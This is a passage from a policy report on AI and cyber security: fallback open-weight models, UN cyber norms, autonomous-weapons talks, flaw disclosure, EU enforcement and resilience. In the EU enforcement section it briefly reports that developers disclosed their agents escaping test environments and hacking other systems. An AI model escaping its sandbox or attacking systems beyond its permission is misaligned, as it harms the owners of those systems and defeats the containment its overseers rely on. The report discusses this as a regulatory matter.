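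3. Attackers keep nearly the same capability, because they can remove the safeguards from open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts.
4. A country can therefore lose its best defensive tools while its attackers keep theirs.
5. Few countries can afford to train competing models, so the rest should secure guarantees of access and keep a fallback that they can run themselves.

The fallback would be an open-weight model stored on domestic computers. Running such a model can require substantial hardware. The developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialised processors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that suitable computing would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with $3–5 billion for a leading cluster. They also recommend sharing facilities between countries and training people to test and run the models.

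A British and American government assessment in July 2026 suggests that such a fallback would be much weaker. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On a test with 41 real browser flaws, it never ran code of its choice, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the full advantage. The tests also measured attacking ability, and a weaker model may be good enough to sort alerts or review code.

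The second step of the argument is the best supported, because a government has now done it. The first step is weaker for now. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say the danger lies mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They also say that spending on basic security would almost certainly protect a poor country better than spending on training models.

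They expect countries to look for alternatives even if Washington offers assurances. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, because Washington could still deny others the use of GPS. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that countries worried about American AI will probably turn to Chinese AI. That would give them a second supplier, but China could restrict its future models too.

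### Norms among states

States also try to limit what they do to one another. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations proposed 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly asked all states to be guided by them. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law or attack one another's computer emergency teams. They should also not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations.

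The territorial norm can help when attribution is weak, because a victim can ask a government to shut down a server without first proving who runs it. But AI agents can run on rented machines in a dozen countries, and each host government may see only a small part of the attack. No court enforces the norms, and they carry no set penalty. A state that breaks one mainly risks sanctions or retaliation, and other states will hesitate to respond if they aren't sure whom to blame.

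Evidence that such norms change behaviour is hard to interpret. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. American indictments and Chinese military reforms may explain much of the decline. The agreement also involved only two governments, which could monitor each other and had much else to bargain over.

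Having more actors matters most where a single violation would be disastrous. If 100 actors each have a 95% chance of obeying a norm in a given year, about five will break it. A norm against ordinary espionage would be a great success if it reduced the number of offenders from 20 to five, but five would be far too many if the norm covered a weapon that could kill millions.

Rules for autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The mandate does not yet prevent anyone from building or using such weapons. According to an internal memo described by DefenseScoop,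 the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, about a year before the experts are due to finish.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count drones, but a software update could let a drone that needed a human operator choose its own targets. This is another form of Jervis's problem of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones, since a permitted system and a forbidden one may look identical from outside.

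### Rules for the people who find flaws and build models

The norm for disclosing software flaws is easier to enforce. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a date for publication, often 90 days later. If the maker does nothing, the researcher can publish without anyone's permission. This threat is credible, and the researcher can carry it out without identifying an attacker.

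Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publicly disclosing a vulnerability made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Disclosure also informs attackers, so faster patches do not prove that users suffered less harm.

AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret for long periods. If other people discover a given flaw once a year on average, the chance that somebody else finds it within 90 days is 22%. If AI raises the rate to once a month, the chance is 95%. The maker would then have to publish a patch within about a week to bring the chance back to 22%. Large companies with automated testing can do this much more easily than volunteers who maintain a program in their spare time.

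Rules for AI developers have a different problem, because regulators get much of their information from the developers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the companies' tests.

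The Commission can use these powers without proving that a developer wanted its agents to attack anyone. But heavy fines could discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces the maximum fine of €600 million for an incident, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. Hiding it then costs €60 million on average, and reporting it costs €600 million. The Commission can't raise the fine for hidden incidents above the legal maximum, so it would have to keep fines for reported incidents below €60 million to make reporting less expensive than hiding. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend legal protection for developers that disclose. They also warn that regulators give too little attention to how developers deploy and contain their models, compared with the terms of public release.

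Developers might also agree to slow down together, since one that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. In the United States, antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

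Guidance could usefully distinguish sharing information about attacks from agreeing to delay products. Sharing a newly discovered method of attack helps every developer protect its users and does not obviously raise prices. A joint delay restricts what customers can buy, even if for a good reason. A voluntary agreement among four companies may gain some time, but it would bind only those companies, and many others can build the technology, including developers of open-weight models elsewhere.

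### Whether resilience is the neglected defence

Resilience is needed partly because access controls and norms have limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making models behave well and limiting who can have them will not be enough. They argue that society needs a broad set of defences and that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They also expect organisations and institutions to change more slowly than AI, which suggests that work on resilience has to begin early.

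The claim of neglect is hard to assess. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. That is a lot of money and attention, but the money may not all be spent, and almost any safety project could count as resilience. Kapoor and colleagues also made their claim while announcing a new research organisation that will work on the subject.

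Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A power company that relies on an AI system needs a way to keep supplying electricity when the system fails or when a government withdraws it, as happened in June 2026.

One objection is that research meant for defence can help attackers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that a model's cyber abilities help both attackers and the companies that defend systems. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which attackers would find ten on their own. Researchers publish a tool that finds all 100, and defenders repair 80 before attackers start using it. Attackers now have 20 flaws to exploit instead of ten, so the research has made things worse. It would have helped only if defenders had repaired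 more than 90.

The objection applies much less to other kinds of resilience. Attackers gain little when a hospital practises working on paper, a factory keeps spare parts or a city has a second water supply. Backups are also fairly safe to encourage if an intruder cannot delete them. Cost is a better reason for caution, because spare capacity sits idle most of the time and a firm that pays for it may be at a disadvantage against competitors that don't.

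Governments could measure how well organisations recover from losing an AI system more cheaply than they do now. They could switch off the system during an exercise, time how long the organisation takes to restore its essential services, and repeat the test a year later. If they chose at random which organisations received help first, they could also tell how much of any improvement the help had caused.
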